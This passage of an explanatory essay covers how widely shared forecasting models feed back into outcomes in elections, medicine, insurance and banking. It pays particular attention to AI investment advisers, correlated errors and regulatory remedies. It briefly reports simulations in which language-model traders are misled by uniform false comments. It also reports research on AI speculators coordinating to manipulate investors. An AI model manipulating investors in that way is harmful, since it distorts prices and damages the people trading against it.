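Even if forecasts keep some people from voting, they may not change who wins. Suppose the leader would get 520,000 votes and the opponent 480,000. To erase that lead, the forecast would have to keep home 40,000 more of the leader's supporters than of the opponent's, or about one in 13 of the leader's supporters. If the leader would get 504,000 votes and the opponent 496,000, one in 63 would be enough. But an accurate forecaster with the same margin of error would give that leader only a 58% chance of winning, so supporters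 would have little reason to be complacent. A forecast is most likely to change the winner when it wrongly shows a close race as safe.

One election also reveals very little about the feedback. Suppose that publishing the 84% forecast lowers the leader's share of the vote by one percentage point, which reduces the true chance of winning to 69%. If the response is proportional to how far the forecast is above 50%, a forecast of about 74% would be correct after publication. But the leader either wins or loses, and neither result can show which of the three figures was right.

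### How these cases differ from finance

| Forecast | Who acts on it | What changes | Role of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility, in a bank's risk limit | Many traders | Price moves and losses | Carry the effect to other banks |
| Death after cardiac arrest | Doctors and a family | Possibly whether the patient dies | None |
| Septic shock | Doctors | Whether the patient goes into shock | None |
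| Crime in an area | A police force | The record, and perhaps crime | None |
| An election result | Many voters | Possibly turnout, and the winner if the race is close | None |

In finance, one bank's forced sales affect other banks through prices, so the feedback depends on how many people use the model. In medicine, a doctor's decision to withdraw life support affects other patients only later, when doctors treat the death as evidence or a model is retrained on it. Elections are more like finance, because many people react to the same published number and together produce a single result.

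When a market price is wrong, outsiders can also profit by correcting it. In August 2007, the shares that quantitative funds had been forced to sell recovered within days, and anyone who had bought them made a profit. Nobody makes a similar profit by patrolling an area that a program rated low-risk, or by treating a patient who a model predicted would not recover. These models' mistakes can therefore last until someone deliberately looks for them.

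## When most of an industry relies on the same model

A hospital that uses a bad prognostic model harms its own patients, but doctors elsewhere may notice that similar patients recover. If every hospital uses the same model, nobody can make that comparison. Wide adoption also means that users' mistakes no longer cancel out, and that their combined actions may become large enough to change the outcomes they are forecasting.

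### Errors that don't average out

Suppose $N$ insurers each estimate the cost of a bad hurricane season. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two insurers have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

As $N$ grows, the last term shrinks to nothing, but $\rho\sigma^2$ remains. If a single estimate is typically off by 30%, the average of all the estimates is typically off by this much:

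| Number of insurers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 15% | 21% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% | 21% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred estimates are about as good as two independent ones. In general, a very large group of estimates with correlation $\rho$ is about as good as $1/\rho$ independent ones.

Correlation matters even more for how many insurers fail together. Suppose there are 50 insurers, and each has a 5% chance of underestimating the cost so badly that a bad season would bankrupt it. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more make such an error is about one in 6,000. If they all use the same model and make the same error, the chance that all 50 do is one in 20. The average number of insurers at risk of bankruptcy is 2.5 in both cases, so an insurer or a regulator who looks at one company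 at a time will see no difference.

Insurers' forecasts don't affect whether a hurricane arrives, so insurers' errors can be perfectly correlated without any performativity.

### Catastrophe models in insurance

Records of past disasters are too short to show how often the worst ones happen, so insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms or earthquakes and estimate the damage to insured buildings. A few specialist firms supply most of these models. In the Oxford Martin School's *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015), Anders Sandberg attributes the lack of variety to the market for models, competition between insurers, and regulation. An insurer may have more to explain if it departs from a model its regulator already knows. If its own model gives higher losses, it must charge more than its rivals or ignore the model.

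Sandberg was describing work by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the insurer Amlin. They published a white paper with 30 contributors, including regulators and firms that sell catastrophe models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). Amlin's head of underwriting modelling compared the danger to subprime mortgages, telling the trade magazine Leader's Edge (2015) that "the whole market went at the same time" when the default models proved wrong.

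Sandberg adds that people tend to compare models with other models instead of with reality, and that a successful career in predicting risk may be just luck. A simple calculation supports the second point. If a model puts the yearly chance of a ruinous storm at 1% and the true chance is 2%, the chance of 20 years without such a storm is about 67%, compared with about 82% if the model were right. Twenty years without a ruinous storm are therefore almost no evidence for the model. However, Sandberg's argument is based on how firms use models, and he doesn't estimate how closely their errors are correlated.

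Insurance has some feedback too. Cheap cover can encourage people to build on an exposed coast. Sandberg also mentions reinsurance spirals, in which insurers insure one another and a loss that one of them passes on comes back to it. But these effects are slow or rare compared with those in a market, where the users' average error directly affects the price.

Suppose 1,000 banks forecast a share's volatility, each forecast is typically off by 4 percentage points, and the feedback strength β is 0.5. If the errors are independent, the average forecast is off by about 0.1 points and hardly affects the market. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 2.8 points, and acting on it shifts actual volatility by 1.4 points. Shared actions can also move the outcome when forecasts contain no error. In Danielsson's model, the banks know the true volatility and still raise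 it by obeying their limits.

### How alike are AI models?

The share of Americans who say they use AI to help manage their finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year, according to a TD Bank figure that Woods (2026) cites in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*. When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, computer scientists call it an algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that a monoculture can make a group worse off even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what its users had before. In the insurance example, each company might have had an 8% chance of a ruinous underestimate using its own methods. Switching to the shared model lowers that chance to 5% but makes it possible for all 50 companies to fail together.

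In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across more models would lower the variance, but not below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. By this measure, averaging a thousand such models would reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

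More capable models agreed with one another more, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. This suggests that buying from several companies would not add much variety. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the models were also small, cheap ones. Some of the correlation also reflects sensible reactions rather than error, because the scenarios varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and two models that react sensibly to the same trend will count as correlated.

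Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were run by a single family of language models, and the others bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when there were more language-model traders. With no random traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model family. The traders' correlated behaviour did no harm here because the information they shared was correct.

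In another version, every trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. A trader who believed this would value a $100 share at $77 to $80. When language models did all the trading, the average gap grew to between five and seven times the gap in a market of random traders. Only 42% to 68% of orders, depending on the model, pushed the price towards its true value, compared with all orders when the comments were neutral.

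This shows that false news can mislead language models when every source agrees, and that prices become less accurate when all the models are misled. Real news sources seldom all agree for long, and the simulation had no informed trader who could profit from the mistake. It also never mixed model families, so it can't show whether a more varied group would have done better.

### When AI advisers share a risk rule

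Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates AI agents that manage portfolios for many clients. The formula for the correlation between two clients' views is

$$\bar\rho = (1-h)\left[\rho_x + (1-\rho_x)H\right],$$

where $h$ is the part of a view that is specific to the client, $\rho_x$ is the correlation between models from different providers, and $H$ is the chance that two clients use the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes $H$ about 0.66. Kohli assumes an $h$ of 0.4 and takes a $\rho_x$ of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence on this point. The result is a correlation of 0.49, equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors. Even an endless supply of equally popular providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

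The simulated agents trade 20 large American shares, with returns drawn from actual returns in 1990–2022. If agents manage 1% of the market, their trading lowers the index by at least 0.62% in one five-day period out of a hundred. The figure rises to 1.41% if they manage 5% and 2.16% if they manage 15%. The damage grows more slowly than adoption, whereas in the earlier volatility example the second half of the market to adopt a model caused most of the harm. The difference comes largely from Kohli's assumption that the price impact of the agents' orders grows with the square root of their size, as research on large trades suggests, so each further sale lowers prices less than the one before.

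These falls don't depend on how many providers there are. Replacing the current mix with ten equally popular providers changed the size of the falls by 0%, give or take 5%. An agent that likes one share sells others to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money within the market. Market-wide selling comes from the agents' risk rules. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when measured volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. All of them estimate volatility with the RiskMetrics weighting, so they tend to sell together. In this simulation, the shared risk model causes the falls, much as VaR limits do in the theory of bank trading, and the shared language model has little effect.

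The number of providers does matter when one of them makes a mistake. Kohli gave one provider's clients an overly pessimistic reading of the news for five days. The index fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it served 10%.

Kohli also simulated past crises with the agents added. If they had managed 10% of the market in 2020, shares that fell by 39.7% would have fallen by another 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, the agents would have raised the lowest point by about 1.5 percentage points, because they sold early and bought back before prices reached it. These averages come from only three runs of the simulation. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the simulation has no investors who buy because they know the sellers were forced to sell.

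### Adding feedback to correlated errors

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine the two effects of adoption in one equation. Let $\varphi$ be the share of institutions that use AI and $\rho$ the similarity of their signals. Let $b$ be the fraction of any mispricing that passes into a company's real value, for example because a low share price makes it harder to borrow. With $\lambda'$ for the price impact of an order, they define

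$$r = \frac{\varphi\,\rho\,b}{\lambda'}, \qquad \text{multiplier} = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Here $r$ has the same role as the feedback strength β in the retraining formula. If $b$ is zero, $r$ is zero and the multiplier is 1, however similar the signals are. Correlated errors then add volatility, but nothing amplifies it. This holds only in models that, like theirs, leave out forced selling by borrowers and by banks with risk limits.

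They estimate that $r$ lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54. A fall of 10% would then become a fall of 11.8% to 15.4%. But the multiplier is a calibration, not a measurement of any market. They infer the 70% adoption rate behind this range from trends in fund holdings, not from records of AI use. They estimate $b$ from how long prices stay away from fundamental values, and acknowledge that this mixes feedback with investors' ordinary learning.

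Meng and Chen also conclude that $r$ rises faster than adoption, because $\lambda'$ falls as more institutions use AI. This is the least secure part of their argument, because a lower price impact means that each order moves the price less. That should weaken the feedback, as it does in the hedging formula. Meng and Chen treat the fall in $\lambda'$ as a loss of market depth, but they define price impact as the inverse of depth, so a fall would mean more depth. The multiplier would still steepen if $\lambda'$ were constant, for the same reason as in the adoption example with $1-\beta$.

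In their model, people also lose skills they have handed over to AI, which makes adoption hard to reverse. In their simulation, moving to a monoculture takes about 8 years and moving back takes more than 15. The ratio depends on how fast they assume people forget.

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, start with the price itself. They assume that it drifts towards the valuation $r_t$ that the dominant model implies:

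$$ds_t = \epsilon\,(r_t - s_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the price, $\epsilon$ is the strength of the pull and $dW_t$ is random news. Suppose a share trades at $100, the dominant model gives it a value of $110 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1 a day. After ten days the expected price is $106.30, whether or not the share is worth $110. The pull also makes the market look predictable. If random news has a standard deviation of $1 a day, then after 100 days the price would have a standard deviation of $10 without the pull and about $2.20 with it.

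Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that there is a stable strategy, which remains the best response to the prices its own use creates. As with a stable point of retraining, its users have no reason to change. The results come from theory and simulation. They assume the pull towards the model and do not estimate $\epsilon$ from real prices.

### What market data show so far

Klement, an investment strategist, writes in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (2026) that he has to rely on simulations because AI-driven investing is not yet a major share of market activity. The available market data cover what investors own and provide little evidence of whether AI has moved prices.

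Large American investment managers must report their shareholdings every quarter. Meng and Chen compared these reports on a scale where 1 means that two portfolios have identical proportions. Average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the next six years, and reached 0.131 during the pandemic in 2020. Even at 0.100, the average pair of portfolios has little in common. Meng and Chen chose 2016 as the start of the AI period, but other changes after that date, such as the growth of index funds and of a few huge technology companies, would also make portfolios more alike. They tried to separate the causes statistically and call the evidence suggestive.

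*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) provides more direct evidence from the trading records of customers who gained access to an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Customers who adopted it moved 7.6 percentage points more of their investment from individual shares into index funds. The return they lost by diversifying too little fell by 0.43 percentage points on average. The advice seems to have helped them while making their portfolios more alike. Similar portfolios don't necessarily mean that customers will all sell at the same time, and data from one platform can't show an effect on market prices.

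Regulators have so far reported more exposure than damage. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial authorities, wrote to the G20 countries in August 2026. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) lists his concerns as high valuations of AI companies, borrowing by investors and cyber attacks. None of these is a case of AI advisers selling together. Canadian regulators cited a worldwide IT outage in July 2024, which cost about $5.4 billion, as an example of dependence on a few suppliers. Like a shared catastrophe model, a shared computer system can fail for everyone at once without feedback through prices.

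### What could limit the effect

Competition between AI providers would limit the damage from one provider's mistake, but it would do less about errors that all providers share. Kim and colleagues, cited by Ross and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. Competition can also reduce variety, since most customers will choose whichever model seems best.

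Clients also have different goals and tell their advisers different things. In Kohli's formula, raising the client-specific part of each view from 40% to 80% raises the number of independent investors from about 2 to 6. Yet in the simulation, this change made the worst market-wide falls about 6% larger. According to Kohli, when clients crowd into some shares and out of others, those trades partly absorb the later selling. More varied opinions remove this effect but leave the shared risk rules in place. Different goals would help more if they led clients to reduce risk at different times.

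Language models may also be less likely than people to follow a crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments in which each participant has private information and can also see what the market is doing. The models relied more on their private information than human participants did, although Hansen and Lee could still get them to herd by telling them to maximise profit. More importantly, these experiments test imitation, and two advisers that run on the same model can reach the same wrong conclusion without either one having any information about the other.

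The strongest reason for optimism is that outsiders can profit by buying what others dump, as they could in August 2007. The simulations by Kohli and by Ross and colleagues don't include such buyers. But these buyers need spare capital and must be confident that the sellers aren't acting on bad news.

Traders can also make more money by following the crowd. In the example with the $110 valuation, a trader who knows that the model's users will push the price up should buy at $100, which moves the price towards $110 even faster. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on a more deliberate version, in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

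In insurance, betting against a shared model takes much longer to pay off. A company that thinks its rivals underestimate hurricanes could buy reinsurance from them at their low prices and collect when the storm comes. If the true chance of that storm is 2% a year, the company has an even chance of paying premiums for 34 years without collecting.

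## Detecting the feedback and limiting it

Forecasts can affect volatility, loan defaults and deaths in intensive care, so a bank or a hospital could collect outcomes for decades without discovering that its model is wrong. Insurers will eventually discover a bad hurricane model, because their forecasts don't affect the storms.

### Why a backtest can't find it

Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank that uses its own market-risk model must count the days on which its loss exceeded its 99% VaR over the last 250 trading days. Up to four of these breaches count as a pass. If the chance of a breach is 1% a day, the model passes 89% of the time, whether that chance arises naturally or because of what the model's users do. Five or more breaches can raise the bank's capital requirement, and breaches cluster in turbulent weeks, so the test can add to the pressure to sell.

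Comparing models doesn't reveal feedback. Danielsson and co-authors report on the economics site VoxEU that in crises the highest of six common risk forecasts was often more than ten times the lowest, even among models that had passed their backtests. Gaps this large show that some of the models are misspecified, but all six use the same price history, so if their users' trading had doubled volatility, all six forecasts would include the doubling.

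Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when feedback does become visible. Suppose an analyst finds the best fit to data collected while one model was in use, then checks it on data collected under another. If outcomes respond in a straight line and the loss is squared error, the extra error is

$$\beta^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(h_{\text{new}}(X) - h_{\text{old}}(X))^2\big],$$

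where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' forecasts. While the same model stays in use, the extra error is zero however large β is. In the volatility example with a β of 0.5 and a stable forecast of 20%, switching to a model that forecasts 16% would lower volatility to 18%. The old fit would be wrong by two points, half the change in the forecast. A test for feedback therefore needs forecasts that vary for some reason other than the outcome itself.

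### Two refits and a ratio

Retraining changes the forecast without anyone planning an experiment, at least until it reaches a stable point. Hardt shows that two rounds can be enough to measure the feedback. Take the volatility forecasts 10, 15 and 17.5. The first refit raised the forecast by 5 and the second by 2.5, so

$$\beta = \frac{17.5-15}{15-10} = \frac{2.5}{5} = 0.5.$$

The first refit gave 15 while a forecast of 10 was in use. Feedback contributed half of that forecast, or 5, so the model-independent part is $15 - 0.5 \times 10 = 10$. The stable point is then $10/(1-0.5) = 20$, which the analyst could adopt at once instead of retraining repeatedly. If the retraining includes a penalty $\delta$, both the feedback ratio of 0.5 and the model-independent part must be multiplied by $1+\delta$.

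The method assumes that outcomes respond linearly and that users have fully reacted before each refit. It also assumes plentiful data, which is a problem for volatility. Even if returns follow a bell curve, each refit on a year of daily prices has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the estimate of β is 0.5, give or take 0.2. One round later, the forecast moves half as far and the error in the estimate of β more than doubles.

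The most fragile assumption is that the market itself stays the same over both rounds:

| What really happened | Forecasts | β by Hardt's formula | True β |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model-independent part stayed at 10 | 10, 15, 17.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It rose from 10 to 11 before the second refit | 10, 15, 18.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| No feedback, but outside events raised volatility to 15 and then 17.5 | 10, 15, 17.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

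In the second row, a change of one point also moves the estimated stable point from its true value of 22 to 26.7. Anyone who sees only the forecasts cannot tell the first and third rows apart. Hardt derives the same problem in general form, showing that once the market or its response drifts, the ratio isolates β only with further assumptions about the drift. The method is therefore least reliable in a crisis, when a bank would most like to know how much of the turbulence comes from its own industry.

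### Random forecasts and groups without the model

Randomizing the forecast can separate its effect on volatility from the effect of news. Suppose a firm supplies the whole market with volatility forecasts and tosses a coin each month to decide whether to publish 18% or 22%. If β is 0.5, volatility would average 19% in months with the lower forecast and 21% in months with the higher one, and the effects of outside events would average out over time. But because a month of daily returns measures a volatility of 20% only to within about 3 points, it would take about 20 years to get the standard error of β down to 0.1.

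Tossing a separate coin for each of 100 unrelated shares would cut that to under three months. Real shares are related, though, and traders who sell one to buy another spread the effect. Regulators have run trials of this kind. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended a restriction on short selling for every third share on a list of about 3,000, then compared those shares with the rest. Nobody seems to have run such a trial with a risk model.

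Lenders can experiment more easily, because one borrower's interest rate has little effect on other borrowers. If the lender in the credit example randomly charges half of its 1,000 small firms 9% and the other half 17%, it should see about 40 defaults in the first group and 70 in the second. The gap of six percentage points has a standard error of two, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. The experiment would cause about 30 defaults if the lender had been charging everyone 9%, and prevent about 30 if it had been charging everyone 17%.

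A hospital could hide a model's forecasts from the doctors of randomly chosen patients and use those patients' outcomes to check and retrain the model. This works only if using the model hasn't already changed how the doctors treat patients without it. In a market, even a bank that ignores VaR trades at prices moved by banks that use it, so comparing the two groups would miss the effect they share.

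### Learning from past predictions

Because experiments are expensive, analysts need to know how much they can learn from ordinary records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's features and the forecast that person received. This requires an organisation to keep its old forecasts. Even then, the method usually fails because a deployed model gives the same forecast to everyone with the same features. The analyst therefore can't tell whether the features or the forecast affected the outcome.

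The effect of forecasts on outcomes can provably be detected under any of three conditions. Two of them are some randomness in the forecasts, which a firm may have added for another reason, such as privacy, and a forecast that comes in steps. For example, suppose a lender charges 9% interest below a forecast default rate of 10% and 17% above it. Borrowers at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical apart from the interest they pay, so a jump in defaults between them suggests that the higher interest caused it.

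The remaining condition is that the deployed model is more complex than the real relationship it models. Suppose the risk of default falls smoothly as income rises, but an overfitted model forecasts an unusually high risk for people earning $41,000. If they then default more often than people earning $40,000 or $42,000, the forecast probably caused the difference. The errors in Black's option sheets could be used in the same way to test whether his forecasts affected prices.

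The proofs assume that a forecast affects only the person it is about and leaves everyone's features unchanged. This assumption is much more realistic for a lender or a hospital than for a stock market.

Sudden changes in a model or a rule can substitute for randomization if their timing is unrelated to the outcome. Moody's introduction of finer grades in 1982 and the introduction of same-day options in stages were useful for this reason. Most changes in financial rules are less useful, because regulators make them after a crisis, when volatility would probably have fallen anyway.

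Records of positions help where the forecasts don't vary, because they show who will have to trade. Researchers have used them to estimate how market makers' hedging affects share prices. Kohli tests a warning index built from public returns, an estimate of price impact and the total orders of AI advisers. Across 240 simulated economies, the index explained 56% of the variation in the next period's forced falls, while the similarity of the advisers' opinions explained 12% and the market shares of their providers explained none. A supervisor would need only order totals from firms, which can add them up without revealing any client's trades. The index still needs a trial in a real market.

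### Making estimates slower

A bank whose risk estimate changes slowly won't have to sell much after a few bad days. Suppose the bank's limit allows it to hold $100 million of shares, and volatility then jumps from 16% to 40% and stays there for ten days.

| How the bank estimates volatility | Holding allowed before | Holding allowed after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| RiskMetrics weighting | $100 million | $54 million |
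| Equal weights, last 250 days | $100 million | $91 million |
| Equal weights, last 1,000 days | $100 million | $97 million |
| Fixed at a past crisis level of 40% | $40 million | $40 million |

Daníelsson recommends longer periods because they make the forecasts more stable. Since the financial crisis, the Basel rules have also required banks to calibrate part of their market-risk capital to a year of severe stress, as in the last row. The drawback is a smaller holding in calm years or, with a long window and no stress data, a limit that stays too loose after the danger has become real. Using the same stress year can also lead banks to crowd into the same assets, because any that happened to do well in 2008 will be attractive to all of them.

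The United States is about to slow down a different estimate, the losses large banks would suffer in an imaginary recession. The Federal Reserve calculates these losses each year and uses them to set the banks' capital requirements. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to average the results over two years. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that averaging will begin in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in requirements by about half. Averaging would halve the swings if successive results were unrelated. If losses built up over several years, it would smooth much less and mostly delay the increase.

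The same reform invites the public to comment each year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against it, had warned that disclosure would weaken the test, partly because of "the potential for gaming by banks" (Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). A bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates, as the builders of mortgage securities did. Barr also objected to the Fed keeping requirements at "outdated levels" while it collects comments (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

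### Capital, margin and leverage

Suppose a bank has $5 million of capital, $100 million of assets and a capital requirement of 5%. A 1% fall in prices leaves it with $4 million of capital, which supports only $80 million of assets, so it has to sell $19 million. If the regulator lowers the requirement to 4% after the fall, the bank can keep all its assets. The countercyclical capital buffer in the Basel rules applies this idea. Regulators raise this extra requirement, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, in a credit boom and release it in a downturn.

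The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020. American regulators had never raised theirs, so they had nothing to release. The effect of the British cut is hard to isolate because the government and the Bank supported lending in several other ways that month. From 2000, Spain made its banks build up reserves against future loan losses, but the property bust used them up, and the country later borrowed about €41 billion from European funds to rescue its banks. Regulators also have to decide when times are good, and if they use a model of credit growth for this, lenders have a reason to move loans to where the model doesn't count them.

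A margin floor sets a minimum for the deposits that clearing houses collect. In the earlier clearing-house example, one extreme day raised the estimated volatility from 1% to 2.2%. If margin could never fall below the level for a volatility of 1.6%, the same day would raise it by about 40% instead of more than doubling it. But traders would have to tie up 60% more money on quiet days, which may push some of them into markets that don't use a clearing house. European clearing houses must choose among three safeguards, one of which is a floor based on ten years of prices. These safeguards didn't prevent large margin calls in March 2020, when requirements at clearing houses worldwide rose by roughly $300 billion.

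A limit on leverage doesn't depend on a volatility estimate, so recalibration can't tighten it, but losses can still force investors to sell. An investor exactly at a leverage limit of $L$ whose assets fall 1% in value has to sell $L-1$ percent of the original assets to stay within the limit, which is 19% at a leverage of 20 and 4% at a leverage of 5. A limit therefore helps mainly by keeping leverage low before the loss.

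After the gilt crisis of 2022, the Bank of England recommended that liability-driven funds be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. If a fund's gilts lose 10% for every half-point rise, its leverage can be at most about 2, compared with 3 in the earlier example. In January 2025, 30-year yields rose above their 2022 peak without another wave of forced selling. That is encouraging, though yields had risen much more slowly than in 2022.

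A simple leverage limit makes banks hold as much capital against a Treasury bond as against a risky loan of the same size. Banks at the limit therefore have a reason to choose the loan, because it earns more. They may also refuse to buy Treasuries when other investors are selling. The Federal Reserve responded to this problem in 2020 by leaving Treasuries out of large banks' leverage calculation for a year.

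### Different rules, slower trades and halts

If a risk limit is tight, traders will look for assets whose risk the model understates. A second column on VoxEU calls this "error maximisation" and argues that it gets worse the more widely a model is used, which is a reason to want a variety of models. But banks that can choose freely will tend to pick whichever approved model gives the lowest capital requirement, and the variety will disappear.

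Earlier American reforms made stress testing less varied. *Risk.net*'s article *DFAST monoculture is its own test* reports that most banks are now less obliged to produce figures with their own models. Banks also have less reason to look for risks that the Fed's scenario leaves out.

In Kohli's simulation of AI advisers, shared rules for cutting risk caused the market-wide falls, so the remedies that worked changed those rules or the resulting trades. Giving clients different volatility targets, spreading trades over several days and limiting the agents' participation in trading together reduced the worst market-wide falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Different targets worked best against selling triggered by volatility, and slower trading against selling triggered by losses. A real client might object to selling slowly, because whoever sells last gets the lowest price.

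Trading halts stop the orders themselves. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, which happened on four days in March 2020. Nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts. China's experience shows how a halt can create a new feedback, because traders who fear being locked in have a reason to sell before the halt, which brings it closer. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. Three days later the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night.

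### Models that include their own users

The most direct remedy is to include the users' trades in the model. The Basel rules do this to a small extent. They assume that getting out of a position takes a bank from 10 days for the shares of large companies to 120 days for some complex credit products. But the period assumed for each type of asset doesn't depend on how much of the market the bank owns.

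Cont and Wagalath's recalculation of JPMorgan's VaR shows roughly how much a model can miss by leaving out the effect of a bank's own selling on prices. When many firms hold the same positions, the calculation needs data on all of them, which only a supervisor could collect. If banks estimate price impact from recent trading, their measured risk will jump as soon as buyers withdraw, and their risk limits will force them to sell when there are fewest buyers.

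### Should regulation depend on models?

Daníelsson argued in 2001 that regulators should not base rules on risk models at all. Feedback is one of his reasons. Another is that a 99% VaR measures a loss that happens two or three times a year, which has little to do with whether a bank will fail. VaR is also easy to manipulate. A trader who sells insurance against an event with a daily chance of 0.5% could expose the bank to a $50 million loss without raising its VaR, because VaR ignores the size of losses in the worst 1% of cases. He also thinks that unregulated investors such as hedge funds are essential in a crisis, since they can buy when the rules force banks to sell.

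His alternatives are a system in which banks insure one another and capital requirements that vary with the state of the economy. He doesn't work out either in detail, and the insurance system could create a spiral like the one in reinsurance.

Part of the case for keeping risk models comes from the people who use them. The second VoxEU column quotes a risk manager, Jan-Peter Onstwedder, who accepts that any model based on the past has shortcomings but says he needs something practical and objective for setting limits. He asks critics to "please offer an alternative the next time". The column concedes that any rule for controlling risk implies a model. For example, a cap on lending is based on the assumption that more loans mean more risk.

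The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A bank can use a fast-moving model to monitor its traders without using it to set how much they must sell that week. Daníelsson's stronger argument is against making one model a hard limit for everyone, and replacing that model with one standard formula is open to the same objection.

Regulators are nevertheless moving towards standard formulas. Under the American proposal of March 2026, banks would use a standardised approach to market risk unless supervisors approved the banks' own models for individual trading desks, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The proposal would also stop banks using their own models for credit and operational risk. According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, the proposal was still not final in late 2026, whereas most of the Basel package has applied in the European Union since 2025 and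 Britain issued its final rules in January 2026.

A fixed formula reacts less to recent prices, which weakens the volatility loop, but it makes every bank miss the same risks. It may also be expensive. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that market-risk capital would rise by about 89% if banks used only the standardised approach, and by about 30% with the models supervisors currently approve. ISDA represents derivatives dealers, who would pay for the increase, but the gap between its two figures shows that banks would have a strong reason to keep their own models.

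American rules on checking models became looser in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced guidance from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not complying. The guidance recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes and recalibrating a model that has drifted, which is the routine that leads to a stable point. It also recommends considering what happens if several models share the same assumptions or data. But a bank can check this only for the models it uses, and the danger in a crowded market comes from models at other banks.

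Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. They left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because the technology is changing too fast, so the guidance doesn't cover advisers like the ones in Kohli's simulation.
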